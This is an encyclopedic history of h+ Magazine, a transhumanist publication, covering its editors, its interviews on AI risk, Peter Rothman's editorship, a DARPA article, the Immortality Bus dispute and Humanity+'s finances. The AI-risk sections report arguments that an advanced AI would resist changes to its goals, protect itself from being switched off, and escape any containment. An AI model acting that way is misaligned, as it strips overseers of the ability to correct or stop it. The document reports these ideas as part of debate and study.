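# h+ Magazine as a Web Publication: Peter Rothman's Editorship and the Magazine's Decline

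## From downloadable issues to a website with changing editors, 2008 to about 2012

h+ Magazine was an American magazine about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and bounded intelligence. It started in October 2008 as a quarterly that readers downloaded as a PDF. In July 2010 it became a website with no issues, only articles. Humanity+, the nonprofit that published the first issue and later the website, dates from 1998, when Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded it as the World Transhumanist Association.

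Two ideas about AI recur throughout the magazine's history. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. The Singularity is a supposed point at which smarter-than-human AI makes change too fast to foresee. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), an early AI-risk research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supplied the magazine with interviewees, an interviewer and one of its later editors.

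### The five issues

Humanity+ hired R.U. Sirius (Ken Goffman) to edit *h+*. Sirius had co-founded *Mondo 2000*, a cyberculture magazine of the early 1990s. Boing Boing announced *h+* as a free PDF meant to introduce newcomers to transhumanism and give committed transhumanists an outlet. In KurzweilAI's *h+ transhumanist magazine launched* (2008), the publisher, James Clement, described a narrower target audience of college-aged readers and young professionals. Sirius had left by May 2011.

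In his editorial for the first issue of h+ Magazine (2008), Sirius began by observing that almost none of the strangers he met, including people who worked at Google and Microsoft, knew what transhumanism was. He thought this mattered because genetic engineering, advanced AI, longer lives and other changes were arriving at about the same time and would affect one another. If the public heard about them one by one, he thought, it would experience a series of isolated shocks. The magazine would cover them together, and would also carry dissent, "darker visions" and jokes.

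The issue mixed short items on gadgets, such as a Japanese strength-boosting suit and a phone worn under the skin, with interviews with the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey and the novelist Charles Stross. The magazine also covered AGI from the start. Ben Goertzel, who ran the AI companies Novamente and Biomind, wrote about iCub, a humanoid robot whose designs a European consortium had made public. He warned that a video of the robot drumming was a demo and not evidence of a robust technology, but argued that open designs might help a field that industry, governments and universities all underfunded. He was already wondering how to connect iCub to open-source AI software.

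Betterhumans LLC took over as publisher with the second issue. Its press release, published by Nanowerk as *h+ explores the area where our daily lives and science fiction are merging* (2009), describes an issue themed "Is The Future Cancelled", with an introduction to the Singularity featuring the novelist Vernor Vinge. The financial crisis had intervened, and Sirius wanted a more practical feature section on energy, water and scarcity. Anarchivism's *H+ (Magazine)*, an undated wiki entry, lists five issues in all, the last from winter 2009, and credits Sirius as editor of every one. The wiki's season labels are unreliable, however, because they put the second issue in autumn 2009 and the third in spring, whereas Betterhumans released the second in March 2009 as its spring issue.

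The only audience figure from this period is for the first issue. In io9's *Transhumanist Tech Is A Boner Pill That Sets Up a Firewall Against Billy Joel*, Sirius spoke of "over 400,000 clicks on the pdf" and a response that was about 95% positive. By March 2009 Betterhumans LLC was advertising more than 400,000 downloads. Both versions of the figure come from the people who made the magazine. Either could overstate readership, because one person can click a link several times and many people never open the files they download, or understate it, because readers can pass a PDF on to others.

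Accounts of a print edition disagree. Humanity+ now says that the magazine "started in glossy print", but in the first issue the magazine told advertisers that h+ was an online format, that it did not require print-resolution images, and that they should send artwork at 72 dots per inch, which suits a screen. Clement hoped at the launch to reach print by the second or third issue. Five months later Betterhumans LLC was still only promising printed copies and print subscriptions. The Anarchivism wiki lists one issue as also sold on paper in shops, but does not identify it. Most likely, the magazine began as a PDF and a later issue, probably just one, also appeared in print, though the wiki entry is the only evidence for that issue. The PDFs had covers, double-page spreads and full-page advertisements, which may explain why the magazine was later described as glossy print.

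### The break and relaunch of 2010

On 6 April 2010 Humanity+ ended its affiliation programme for other organisations. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity+ Affiliation Program Terminated* (2010) lists the groups that lost their status, including SIAI, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and the Association itself. The Association did not explain the change.

The magazine then went on hiatus on 1 June. KurzweilAI's *H+ Magazine relaunches, published by Humanity+* (2010) reported that it returned on 20 July with a simpler website, with Humanity+ again its publisher and Sirius still its editor. KurzweilAI gave no reason for the seven-week gap, and only the timing suggests a link with the end of the affiliation programme. Sirius spoke of expanding into "various formats" in the coming months and years.

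The relaunch dropped the PDF issue, a format Sirius had chosen deliberately. In 2008 he had called it an online "artifact", a magazine that kept the traditional format to compress its subject into a limited space. Each issue had a cover, a table of contents and a date, and at least one had a theme. From July 2010, the site published articles individually, each with its own date. An editor no longer had to wait for a quarter's worth of material and could run a piece while its subject was in the news. One of the two opening articles was about the BP oil spill.

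When the magazine stopped publishing issues, historians lost a dated record of its editors. The masthead of the first PDF shows who edited the magazine and in which month. On a website, the old name can be overwritten when the editor changes, so the dates of the editors who followed Sirius are vague.

Alex Lightman, the executive director of the magazine's publisher, Humanity+, wrote the oil spill article, one of the two opening pieces. The other was an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at SIAI. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Alex Lightman Appointed Executive Director of Humanity+* credits Lightman with six earlier articles in the magazine, published in 2009.

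### The Yudkowsky interview

Michael Anissimov conducted the interview. Danaylov (2010) had introduced him as SIAI's media director in *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise*, three weeks before the relaunch, so one SIAI staff member was interviewing another. His eight questions were friendly. *Simplified Humanism, Positive Futurism*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, reproduced them under the interview's title. Anissimov asked what Yudkowsky did at SIAI, what he would talk about at the Singularity Summit, whether he was happy with the institute as it turned ten, and why anyone should bother to be rational. The technical questions were about Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's choice of decision theory over machine learning, and how an AI could rewrite itself while keeping its original desires.

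Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way as it improves itself. The rest of the interview's title, about how to keep the universe from being turned into paper clips, refers to the danger of AI without such goals. A powerful AI whose only goal was to make paper clips would have a use for all available matter, including human bodies, and could take it without hating anyone.

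According to the argument about self-modification, an AI judges a proposed change to its own program by its current goals. If the change would give it different goals, its future self would pursue those, and the outcome would usually score badly by the current ones. The AI therefore has a reason to refuse. This protects bad goals as well as good ones, so the first set of goals matters a great deal. Yudkowsky wanted a formal proof that goals could survive self-modification, which helps to explain his interest in decision theory, the mathematical study of how an agent should choose.

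LessWrong readers questioned this point. One asked what the theorem would state and offered a counterexample. Suppose a very powerful being offers the AI an enormous gain, as measured by its present goals, on condition that it adopts new ones. Switching would then serve its present goals, and an AI that always preserved its goals would be making a mistake. Another reader replied that the proof would presumably cover a large class of decision systems and exclude such pathological cases, but conceded that nobody yet had a satisfactory definition of a decision system. The objection does not refute the argument, but it shows that in 2010 the proof was still only a hope, and that even what it would state was unsettled.

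Another reader doubted that pushing the risk close to zero was sensible, and suggested work on containing AGI instead. Others answered that a self-improving AGI able to outwit people would escape any box people designed. The reader then withdrew the suggestion because published advice on containment might persuade development teams that they could stop a dangerous system, and so make them more willing to build one.

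The LessWrong poster called the interview's material basic for anyone who knew Yudkowsky's writing there. For the magazine's wider audience, the interview introduced the SIAI position, which Anissimov's questions did not challenge at length. The magazine published a contrary view later that year, on 15 December 2010, in Monica Anderson's article "Problem Solved: Unfriendly AI".

### The editors after Sirius

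Sirius left between the relaunch and 7 May 2011, when Danaylov, writing as Socrates (2011), introduced him in *R.U. Sirius* as the magazine's former editor-in-chief. Sirius was about to start another website and was writing most of a history of *Mondo 2000*. Danaylov gave no reason for the departure.

The main evidence for what followed is one sentence in the Anarchivism wiki. It lists editors "including" Michael Anissimov, Rachel Haywire, Ben Goertzel and Peter Rothman, who was the editor at the time of writing. The names appear to be in chronological order, but the wiki gives no dates, and the word "including" means there may have been others.

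Anissimov had written the blog *Accelerating Future* since 2006 and raised funds for the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival. If he succeeded Sirius directly, someone whose job was publicising AI risk took charge of the magazine in late 2010 or early 2011. Haywire came from another part of the movement. *Rachel Haywire* (Danaylov, 2012) describes her as a multimedia artist and writer in Los Angeles who had founded the Extreme Futurist Festival, a two-day event for radical performers and technologists. It is not known when or for how long she edited the magazine, or why she stopped.

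The only firm date for Goertzel's editorship is 24 January 2012, when the magazine published an interview with Cliff Joslyn, a researcher who had worked on cybernetics and knowledge systems in the early 1990s. They discussed the "global brain", the idea that people and computers linked by networks may come to work as one thinking system. In Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's record of the interview, *Cliff Joslyn on the Global Brain*, Joslyn (2012) called Goertzel "an old friend and editor" of the magazine. It is unclear how much earlier Goertzel had started. In *Between Ape and Artilect*, Goertzel (2013) wrote that he had written for the magazine, edited it or both "off-and-on" since 2008, which could also mean that he was editor more than once.

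### Goertzel's interviews and the argument over AI risk

*Between Ape and Artilect* collects 26 of these conversations. Goertzel conducted most of them in late 2010 and early 2011 and a few more into 2012, so some may predate his editorship. He emailed each person a list of questions, replied to the answers, and after several rounds edited the correspondence into a continuous dialogue. He estimated that between half and two thirds of the chapters deal mainly with AGI. The others cover life extension, nanotechnology, surveillance and transhumanist religion. He changed only the formatting and some introductions from the magazine versions, so the book is a good guide to what h+ Magazine ran.

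One of the 26 is a conversation with Anissimov on the risks of superintelligence, published on 20 April 2011. The LessWrong discussion *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov* records the main points of disagreement. Anissimov argued that people wrongly treat human intelligence as a kind of ceiling, when humans are "among the stupidest possible species smart enough to launch a civilization". The usual reasoning is that evolution raised intelligence slowly, and that the first species smart enough to build a civilisation would do so soon after reaching that point, while still close to the minimum. A machine could then be far more intelligent than people, and what happened to them would depend on its motives. Anissimov asked whether Goertzel would rather base an AI on Hitler or on Gandhi.

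Goertzel was sure that he could design a working "nanny AI", a limited system that would keep dangerous technologies in check while people learned how to build stronger AI safely. Anissimov challenged that confidence. One LessWrong reader thought he was right to, but agreed with Goertzel that a nanny AI probably requires less understanding than a Friendly AI whose goals stay stable as it rewrites itself. The main question is whether a limited system would be safe before anyone had solved the general problem of AI safety, since an AI strong enough to police the world's laboratories would already be dangerous if its goals were slightly wrong.

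Readers also disputed Anissimov's own claims. One objected that nobody can rank humanity among possible civilisation-builders from a sample of one. Another answered that *Homo erectus* and other extinct human species counted as evidence because they had failed to start a civilisation. The first replied that Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and made complicated tools. One reader thought the comparison with Hitler was too mild, since the range of possible minds is vast and a failed AI need not resemble any human being.

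The book also includes a longer exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then SIAI's executive director. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began on 13 January 2012 with their points of agreement. Both held that involuntary death is bad and avoidable with the right technology, that people can enhance themselves by merging with machines, and that humanity is on a risky course. They disagreed about what an advanced AI would want. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any such system would acquire certain drives, such as protecting itself and gathering resources. In a passage that LessWrong readers discussed, Goertzel answered that the argument relied on evolutionary ideas and seemed to work for a population of distinct AIs. It would then be much weaker for an AI without rivals. The standard reply is that the argument doesn't depend on competition,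 because an AI that someone has switched off cannot achieve its goal, whatever the goal is.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could design an intelligent AI with an all-consuming interest in something like the digits of pi. If he was right, the paper clip scenario is much less convincing. A reader of *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* replied that some people are obsessed with pi, and accused him of generalising from himself. Another reader had assumed that any group competent enough to build such systems would see the danger and prevent it, but wrote that they no longer believed this after reading these interviews.

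Goertzel had a stake in the question. Dambrot (2011), in *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, introduced him in June 2011 as chairman of Humanity+, chief executive of Novamente and leader of OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. Goertzel told Dambrot that his outreach for AGI and for transhumanism overlapped. He was organising a Humanity+ conference in Hong Kong with Gino Yu, whose university laboratory was developing OpenCog for video games, and he hoped that business people who attended might bring projects and eventually money to OpenCog. It would have been awkward for him as a developer if the magazine had taken the position that AGI was too dangerous to build, and he chaired the organisation that published it.

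Little suggests that Goertzel kept the other side out. Besides Anissimov and Muehlhauser, he interviewed Wendell Wallach on machine morality and Paul Werbos on whether humanity will survive, and he was an adviser to SIAI. His role more likely affected the balance within each piece, since he asked the questions, argued back and edited the result. He admitted that he put a lot of his own opinions into the dialogues, partly because "I like to talk too much". Even so, his interviews with SIAI's people gave readers more open disagreement about AI risk than the relaunch interview, in which an SIAI employee questioned a colleague.

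## Peter Rothman's editorship

Ben Goertzel was editing h+ Magazine in January 2012. There is no firm date for any editor between then and 1 October 2015, when The Rational Argumentator, a web magazine run by the transhumanist writer Gennady Stolyarov, published a statement by Peter Rothman and introduced him as h+ Magazine's editor.

Rothman had probably taken over by 2014. *Some Comments About The Transhumanist Project* (Sirius, 2014) includes part of Sirius's answers to questions Rothman asked him on the magazine's website that year. However, Sirius did not call Rothman the editor, and a regular contributor could also have asked the questions. Rothman therefore started between early 2012 and October 2015, most likely in the first three years of that period. The entry in Anarchivism is undated, so it does not narrow the range or show when he stopped.

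A second, almost identically worded introduction to Rothman accompanies Stolyarov's video interview *How Can Virtual Worlds Help to Improve the Physical World?* The interview is undated, but its references include the official site for HoloLens, which Microsoft unveiled in January 2015, so it cannot be earlier than that and could be later than the October statement.

### An engineer's magazine

Rothman was a software engineer and manager, while earlier editors had come from cyberculture publishing, AI-risk advocacy, performance art and AGI research. His early work in virtual reality included displaying financial data and developing an infantry training concept for the US Army. He later led the development of Live365, one of the largest audio streaming services on the internet, and was chief scientist at a company that used biometrics to prevent fraud. While editing h+ Magazine he was also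 researching text analysis for a consumer product, so the magazine was probably not his full-time job.

Rothman's experience with virtual reality helps explain his interest in mixed reality. Stolyarov listed two of his articles, "Welcome To Mixed Reality" and a short review of headsets from the 1990s, and linked separately to the magazine's articles on mixed reality. Mixed reality systems, such as HoloLens, place computer-generated objects in the user's view of a real room. Many people were seeing this technology for the first time in 2015, but Rothman had built applications for its predecessors and could compare the two generations.

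Rothman also needed articles from other writers, and both introductions describe him as looking for "great articles" about the future of technology, humanity, the mind, society and culture. The request was part of his standard biography, so he advertised for writers whenever he appeared on another site. The topics covered almost any transhumanist subject, and the request did not mention a fee, a length or a preferred point of view.

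Outside writers supplied articles such as Micah Redding's on "relational transhumanism", published on 2 October 2014. Redding was answering the "three laws of transhumanism" proposed by Zoltan Istvan, a journalist and novelist, the first of which tells transhumanists to protect their own existence above everything else. According to the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Towards a Relational Transhumanism*, Redding argued that a truly transhumanist future would rest on people recognising how much they depend on one another. If Istvan is right, other people are useful to a transhumanist mainly as means of survival, whereas on Redding's view relationships are part of what a longer or better life would consist of.

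Sirius, the magazine's first editor, also criticized transhumanist habits of thought in his answers to Rothman. He objected to the assumption that enhancements are always improvements. He cited the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's principle that every extension of a human ability comes with an amputation, meaning that a technology that takes over a task can weaken the faculty that used to perform it. He still defended the right of individuals, and possibly of the whole species, to direct their own evolution. By this he meant changes more radical than glasses and mobile phones, through which people might become "something other" in their biology or perception.

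Sirius did not think that this commitment required optimism or rationalism. He saw reason and working technology as the tools for reaching a posthuman condition, but thought somebody could use reason well without treating it as the main thing in life. He described his continuing support for transhumanism as partly "a rare acquiescence to foolish consistency". He hoped that engineers might still bring about the liberation that Timothy Leary, the psychologist and advocate of psychedelic drugs, had imagined. He thought the tools were coming together, but that cultural and environmental trends pointed towards "epic failure". In 2008 he had promised that the magazine would carry dissent, and he wrote some of it himself under Rothman's editorship.

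These two pieces and a February 2015 article about military biotechnology make a sample of three dated articles. One is the editor's interview with a former editor, one is by an outside writer, Redding, and the third has no known author. Redding's article may have appeared elsewhere first, so it could be a repost. The sample is too small to show how much of the website Rothman wrote, commissioned or reposted, or whether the proportions changed. It also favours articles that somebody wanted to promote, keep or criticise, because each is known through another website that reproduced it or linked to it. None of the three is mainly about AGI or its risks, but a sample this small and selective is not evidence that the magazine had lost interest in them.

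### DARPA as a transhumanist agency

The military article appeared on 15 February 2015. Its title began "Biology is Technology" and called the new vision of DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, "H+", meaning transhumanist. DARPA funds speculative research for the American military. A blog reposted the article's opening eight days later without the author's name. Rothman may have written the article himself.

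*Biology is Technology*, published in h+ Magazine in 2015, opens with a short history of DARPA. The United States created the agency after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, so that no rival's technology would surprise it again, and DARPA later took on the task of creating surprises of its own. It had been the leading funder of AI and had supported other transhumanist projects. According to the article, however, the agency had lost direction, and nothing it had done since the internet had affected society as much.

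The author contrasted two DARPA directors. Regina Dugan, who had left for Google, had told Congress in March 2011 that the agency was "a place of doing" and not of "dreamlike musings or fantasies". Under her successor, Arati Prabhakar, it returned to large ambitions. DARPA announced a Biological Technologies Office in spring 2014, and the author suggested few people noticed because the press release came out on April Fool's Day. The agency then held a two-day event in the Silicon Valley area, where leading biotechnologists spoke to scientists, engineers, investors and futurists, along with some contractors and military personnel.

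The article called the new programme "fully transhumanist in its approach" because DARPA wanted to "revolutionize the human situation". It also said that the agency's scientists were "re-defining what it will mean to be human" as they changed the practice and products of bioscience. These passages describe how ambitious DARPA was, but ambition alone does not make a programme transhumanist. Under the usual definition, the research must aim to take people beyond ordinary human limits. A vaccine against every strain of influenza would be hugely ambitious, but it would restore or protect ordinary health, which most opponents of transhumanism also want.

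DARPA's description of its biological work, published at the end of March 2015, does not settle that question. The agency listed programmes to speed up synthetic biology (the design and construction of new biological systems), to outpace infectious diseases and to master new neurotechnologies. Fighting infection is conventional medicine, but neurotechnology, such as a device that connects to the brain, might either restore movement to a paralysed patient or give a healthy soldier a new ability. The magazine had good reason to be interested in the research, but DARPA's list of programmes did not justify the phrase "fully transhumanist".

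The article drew attention from a critic of transhumanism, the Center for Genetics and Society. This American organisation opposes human germline engineering, meaning genetic changes that a person's descendants would inherit. Its *DARPA, Synthetic Biology and Human Germline Engineering* dismissed DARPA's March report as essentially public relations. It mentioned Ed Hammond, a sceptic who had pointed to unaddressed risks from releasing engineered organisms and from engineering vaccines, and the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, who worried that DARPA did not take ethical advice seriously. It then cited the h+ Magazine article as an example of transhumanists being "thrilled by the new vision", calling the article "well-reported" and its title triumphant.

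The compliment carries some weight because it came from an opponent with every reason to point out mistakes. The Center accepted the magazine's reporting but objected to its enthusiasm. However, one article is weak evidence of what transhumanists in general thought. Sirius's remarks from the year before show that at least one prominent supporter was far from triumphant about where technology was heading.

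The article also did not support the Center for Genetics and Society's most serious worry, that government scientists might be secretly modifying the human germline. For that, the Center relied on a report it had heard but could not confirm, that DARPA had brushed off journalists' questions about germline engineering at a press conference. It also cited a remark attributed to Prabhakar in *The Atlantic*, that holding research back because of controversy was not in the interests of DARPA or the nation. The remark shows a willingness to continue controversial work, but not that DARPA was doing any germline work. The post does establish that people outside the movement, including hostile ones, read the magazine's site, though it does not indicate how many.

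### The argument over the Immortality Bus

By autumn 2015, Istvan was running for US president as the candidate of the Transhumanist Party, which he had founded. He publicized his campaign mainly with the Immortality Bus, a 38-foot vehicle made to look like a coffin, in which he planned to cross the country and deliver a Transhumanist Bill of Rights to the Capitol.

Rothman attacked the bus in a statement for an online panel on 1 October 2015. The panel, announced in The Rational Argumentator's *How Can Life Extension Become as Popular as the War on Cancer?* (2015), was part of the Movement for Indefinite Life Extension campaign. Stolyarov, who had endorsed Istvan less than three weeks earlier, read the statement aloud and asked the panellists to respond.

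Most of the statement was about the panel's question, which Rothman thought was badly framed. The War on Cancer began with the National Cancer Act of 1971, which allocated money to research, and he argued that the idea's popularity had "nothing to do with" the act's passage. He also disliked the war metaphor, because in cancer the enemy is the patient's own DNA, and a "war on aging" might sound like a plan to eliminate old people. The two wars would also overlap, since cancer is largely a disease of older people.

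Rothman concluded that transhumanists needed research money, and that most of it came from government. He put the annual American research budget at $65 billion and called crowdfunding "a drop in the bucket" by comparison. He therefore proposed a political action committee (an organisation that raises and spends money to influence elections and policy) to make the case for longevity research in Washington. He also told transhumanists to eat properly, sleep and exercise, because those who did not were in a poor position to lecture the public about long life.

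Rothman used the bus as an example of how not to proceed. He called it a failed campaign that drew fewer than half a dozen people at a time. It was "weird enough to get written up in Vice", he said, but he challenged anyone to name a person or organisation that had funded research because of it. He argued that such publicity could even do harm, since "weird, fringe causes do not attract funding".

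Rothman's argument has some gaps. He asked how many people had supported the 1971 law and, without answering, concluded that public support had played no part. Legislators may well have found it easier to vote for cancer research because voters feared cancer. His complaint about weirdness is also in tension with his claim that popularity is irrelevant, because it assumes that a cause's reputation affects its funding. Both could hold if only the opinions of legislators and funders mattered, but legislators answer to the public. He gave no source for the size of the crowds, and he declared the campaign a failure while the tour was still under way or had only just ended. His narrower point, that the campaign had no evident way to turn press coverage into a research grant, is stronger.

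Stolyarov had instead judged Istvan's campaign as a way to educate the public. In his endorsement of 13 September, published in The Rational Argumentator, he accepted that Istvan would almost certainly lose and rejected some of his policies, including free and compulsory college. But he thought Istvan was telling a wide audience, on a very small budget, that radical life extension was a realistic prospect, and he hoped that people who believed this would press for the removal of legal barriers to it. He also argued that even a few thousand votes would show politicians that some Americans wanted faster innovation.

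Stolyarov compared Istvan with Ron Paul, whose presidential campaigns of 2008 and 2012 won no nomination but, in Stolyarov's view, trained a generation of libertarian activists. The comparison flatters Istvan, who drew a handful of people to each stop. Paul, whom Stolyarov called "an impressive contender", had a large following and could educate far more people. Still, the comparison shows how Stolyarov disagreed with Rothman, who expected progress to come from persuading those who controlled budgets. Stolyarov expected it to come from changing what the public thought possible, which takes longer and is harder to measure.

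Istvan drew a different complaint the day after the panel, when Lincoln Cannon, a religious transhumanist, published a petition in *Transhumanists Should Disavow Zoltan Istvan Candidacy* (Cannon, 2015). The petition accused Istvan of misrepresenting transhumanism, promoting cultural hostility and acting unilaterally. Cannon objected that Istvan presented atheism as part of transhumanism and so made enemies of believers who might have been allies. He also reported that two of Istvan's advisers had resigned within the past week over how Istvan ran the party.

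Unlike Rothman, Cannon thought that Istvan was very good at getting attention and that this was part of the problem, because the public was learning a version of transhumanism that many transhumanists rejected. Stolyarov feared that the petition would divide the movement further. Cannon replied that attention to Istvan might be useful, but only if people also learned that his views were controversial among transhumanists.

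The Lifeboat Foundation's *How the Immortality Bus Changed Transhumanism Forever* defended the bus from Istvan's side about two years after he announced the project. It says that many transhumanists had greeted the plan with "contempt and ridicule", then cites the project's later coverage in *The New York Times*, films and documentaries in production, and a probable home in a major museum as evidence of its fame. It was not a direct reply to Rothman, and it would not have changed the result of his test, since none of these things is research funding. But if the campaign's aim was to be noticed, this fame counts against his claim that it had simply failed.

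Stolyarov did not change his mind. By October 2019 he was chairman of the U.S. Transhumanist Party, and The Rational Argumentator reported that at a meeting in Las Vegas attended by about 45 members of the public, he and his colleagues asked for ideas for activism with an impact similar to the bus's.

Rothman wrote his criticism for Stolyarov's panel, so it is evidence of his own opinion, not of an official position at h+ Magazine. The magazine had already published Redding's objection to Istvan's philosophy, but an editor who was asking the public for articles could easily have published Istvan's supporters too.

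## The slowdown, the surviving archive and Humanity+'s fortunes

Humanity+ does not appear to have announced that h+ Magazine was closing. The latest firmly dated article, the one about DARPA, is from 15 February 2015, and the latest firm date for Rothman as editor is 1 October that year. Neither date is likely to mark the end of publication. So few articles from this period are known that the gaps between them don't show how often the magazine published. It could have dwindled over several years or stopped suddenly.

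*Conferences, Summits, Roundtables, Publications*, a Humanity+ web page about its projects, gives a rough latest date for the end of new articles. It describes the magazine as having "continued as a forward thinking online zine" after its early issues, and the past tense suggests that new articles had stopped by the time the page was written. Humanity+ probably wrote it in late 2023 or early 2024, since it mentions a 2023 summit and plans for 2024. However, the page also lists among the organisation's current aims to "provide the h+ magazine, archive". The comma could separate a magazine from an archive, or be a slip for "magazine archive", which fits the past tense better.

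A tax filing for the year to June 2021, reproduced on the website Siviq, may narrow the range. In it, Humanity+ described one of its activities with a phrase ending "humans in fundamental ways". KurzweilAI had used similar wording in 2010, when it described h+ Magazine as covering trends that "change humans in fundamental ways". Humanity+ therefore probably still counted the magazine among its activities in 2021. The filing is weak evidence that the magazine was publishing new articles, because a nonprofit can reuse an old description, and keeping an archive online is also an activity.

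There is no known successor to Rothman, the last editor in Anarchivism's undated list.

The magazine had already closed once with little notice. According to Gigantico's *H+ Summit @ Harvard*, a report on a 2010 conference, the magazine had shut down before that year's relaunch and its owner had put it up for sale. Many readers may never have known about the closure, according to the report, because the only notice was a letter on the editor's blog. The conference audience learned that Humanity+ had taken the magazine back when someone interrupted a talk to announce it. A second quiet closure, this time with no buyer, would therefore have been consistent with the magazine's history.

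### What readers can still find

The five PDF issues are the easiest part of the magazine to find. A user called Famicoman uploaded all five to the Internet Archive, and Anarchivism links to them there. The copies keep the layout and advertisements as well as the articles.

The web articles are harder to find. It is unclear how much of the magazine is still on hplusmagazine.com, and no complete copy is known to exist elsewhere. Anarchivism names the novelists Michael Moorcock, Rudy Rucker and John Shirley and the media critic Douglas Rushkoff as notable contributors, but does not list their articles or separate the PDF years from the web years. Someone looking for Moorcock's contribution would have to start with the five issues and then search the web.

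The DARPA article shows how to trace a text without its original page. The Center for Genetics and Society criticised it in a 2015 post that gives its title. Searching for the title leads to a blog that copied the article's opening. If either page preserves the original web address, a reader can use it to look for the full article in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of dated copies of web pages. Without such a copy, the reader has the title, the date, the opening and a hostile summary, but no author's name and no ending.

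Articles about AGI have survived better, through LessWrong's copy of the Yudkowsky interview and Goertzel's book of conversations. Articles on subjects with less devoted readers, or by authors who kept no copies, are more likely to have become hard to find. Anyone who reconstructs the magazine from surviving copies will therefore probably overestimate how much of it was about AI.

### Humanity+'s finances

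American nonprofits report their income and spending to the tax authority every year. ProPublica's *Humanity Plus Inc* has figures for most years since mid-2016, but none for 2011 to 2016, which includes the only period when Rothman was certainly editor.

| Year to June | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | $297,491 | $196,237 | $103,329 |
| 2018 | $217,255 | $294,102 | $139,204 |
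| 2019 | $435,114 | $444,272 | $132,465 |
| 2020 | $93,703 | $125,478 | $101,659 |
| 2021 | $27,492 | $61,194 | $68,158 |
| 2023 | $292,831 | $292,164 | $31,072 |
| 2024 | $35,907 | $48,433 | $18,545 |
| 2025 | $263,171 | $268,773 | $12,943 |

The first row allows a rough estimate for the missing years. Humanity+ made a surplus of $101,254 in the year to June 2017 and ended it with net assets of $103,329, so it may have started that year with only about $2,000. It would then have been nearly out of money in mid-2016, nine months after the last firm date for Rothman. This assumes no accounting corrections that year, but there must have been one the following year, when net assets rose despite a deficit of $76,847.

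Revenue swung widely because a few large grants made up much of it. Imperigo's *Humanity Plus Inc* lists grants of $225,750 in 2019, $212,190 in 2022 and $199,999 in 2024, which probably account for much of the revenue in the years to June 2019, 2023 and 2025. Humanity+ kept little of this money. Of the $292,164 it spent in the year to June 2023, Siviq's copy of the filing lists only $23,489 under "other expenses" and nothing for salaries or professional fundraisers. The remaining $268,675 can only be grants or benefits paid to members. About 92% of the spending therefore went to other people's work, leaving $23,489 for nearly everything Humanity+ did itself.

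The organisation was very small in a year without a large grant. Cause IQ's *Humanity Plus* reports that the organisation's revenue for the year to June 2024 included $10,699 in membership dues and that it had no employees. Its president, Natasha Vita-More, received between $1,369 and $16,500 a year as part-time executive director from 2018 to 2021, but nothing in the later years for which ProPublica has figures. The other officers were unpaid throughout.

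ProPublica's summaries have no separate line for the magazine, but they give a rough upper limit on its income. Humanity+ reported no income from programmes or royalties in the years ending June 2018 and June 2019. Its "other revenue", where advertising income might appear, was $3,440 in the first year and $1,453 in the second. Unless Humanity+ recorded advertising as donations, the magazine brought in at most a few thousand dollars a year by then.

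Humanity+ put its effort into other activities, especially events. About 3,500 people watched its online summit in July 2020, according to GiveRadar's *Humanity Plus Inc*. In the accounting year that included later follow-up work on the summit, it ran a video series and a monthly study group on AI, biotechnology and related subjects. Later it supported longevity conferences in South Africa and the transhumanist TransVision conferences in Europe. It also backed coding lessons in Ethiopia through projects called Anyone Can Code and DigiTruck, which are listed in Siviq's copy of the filing for the year to June 2025.

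Humanity+ offers its members videos, newsletters and the H+ Academy, a series of online round tables. By November 2026 its home page, *Elevating the Human Condition*, also advertised an advisory board that examines both predictions of AI doom and utopian hopes for AI. The page did not mention h+ Magazine. The newsletters are the nearest thing to a replacement, but a newsletter mainly carries an organisation's own news and views, whereas the magazine also published outsiders who disagreed with one another.

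### The donations from Jeffrey Epstein

Some of Humanity+'s money came from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who went to jail in Florida in 2008 for sex offences and died in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. *Jeffrey Epstein Hoped to Seed Human Race With His DNA* (Stewart, Goldstein and Silver-Greenberg, 2019), an article in *The New York Times*, described his interest in transhumanism. It reported that one of his charities gave Humanity+ $20,000 in 2011 and that, according to Goertzel's résumé, Epstein's foundation gave $100,000 towards Goertzel's salary. LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people and organisations, quotes the passage but records both sums as a single $120,000 donation in 2011, although the article gave that year only for the $20,000.

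Humanity+ received another $100,000 in 2018, from the foundation Gratitude America. The Harvard Crimson found in tax filings that Epstein had been the foundation's president in 2014. The two $100,000 payments are almost certainly separate. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, his 2026 account of the relationship, Goertzel wrote that his largest grant from Epstein was about $100,000 for a research fellowship at the University of New Mexico in 2001. That grant matches the salary in the newspaper report and came 17 years before the gift to Humanity+, which his list does not include.

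The $20,000 donation that the newspaper reported probably went to AI research. In a May 2011 progress report for Epstein's foundation, OpenCog (2011) stated that Humanity+ had passed on $20,000 from the foundation to a project in Hong Kong, mainly for programmers' salaries. The money was part of the contribution from Goertzel's company Novamente, which had to cover a tenth of the project's cost while the Hong Kong government paid the rest.

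Accounts of the total differ. *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong*, Mycroft's investigation for the *South China Morning Post*, reports that emails released by the US Department of Justice show at least $113,000 for OpenCog between 2010 and 2015. Yeni Şafak's summary of that investigation, *Epstein funded Hong Kong AI research through disgraced financier's grants* (2026), says this money passed through Humanity+. Goertzel reconstructed his own list from the emails and warned that some details might be slightly wrong. His list puts only $40,000 through Humanity+, in 2011 and 2013. It also includes $100,000 towards Hong Kong projects without naming the organisation that handled it, so the accounts may differ mainly in how they label the same payments.

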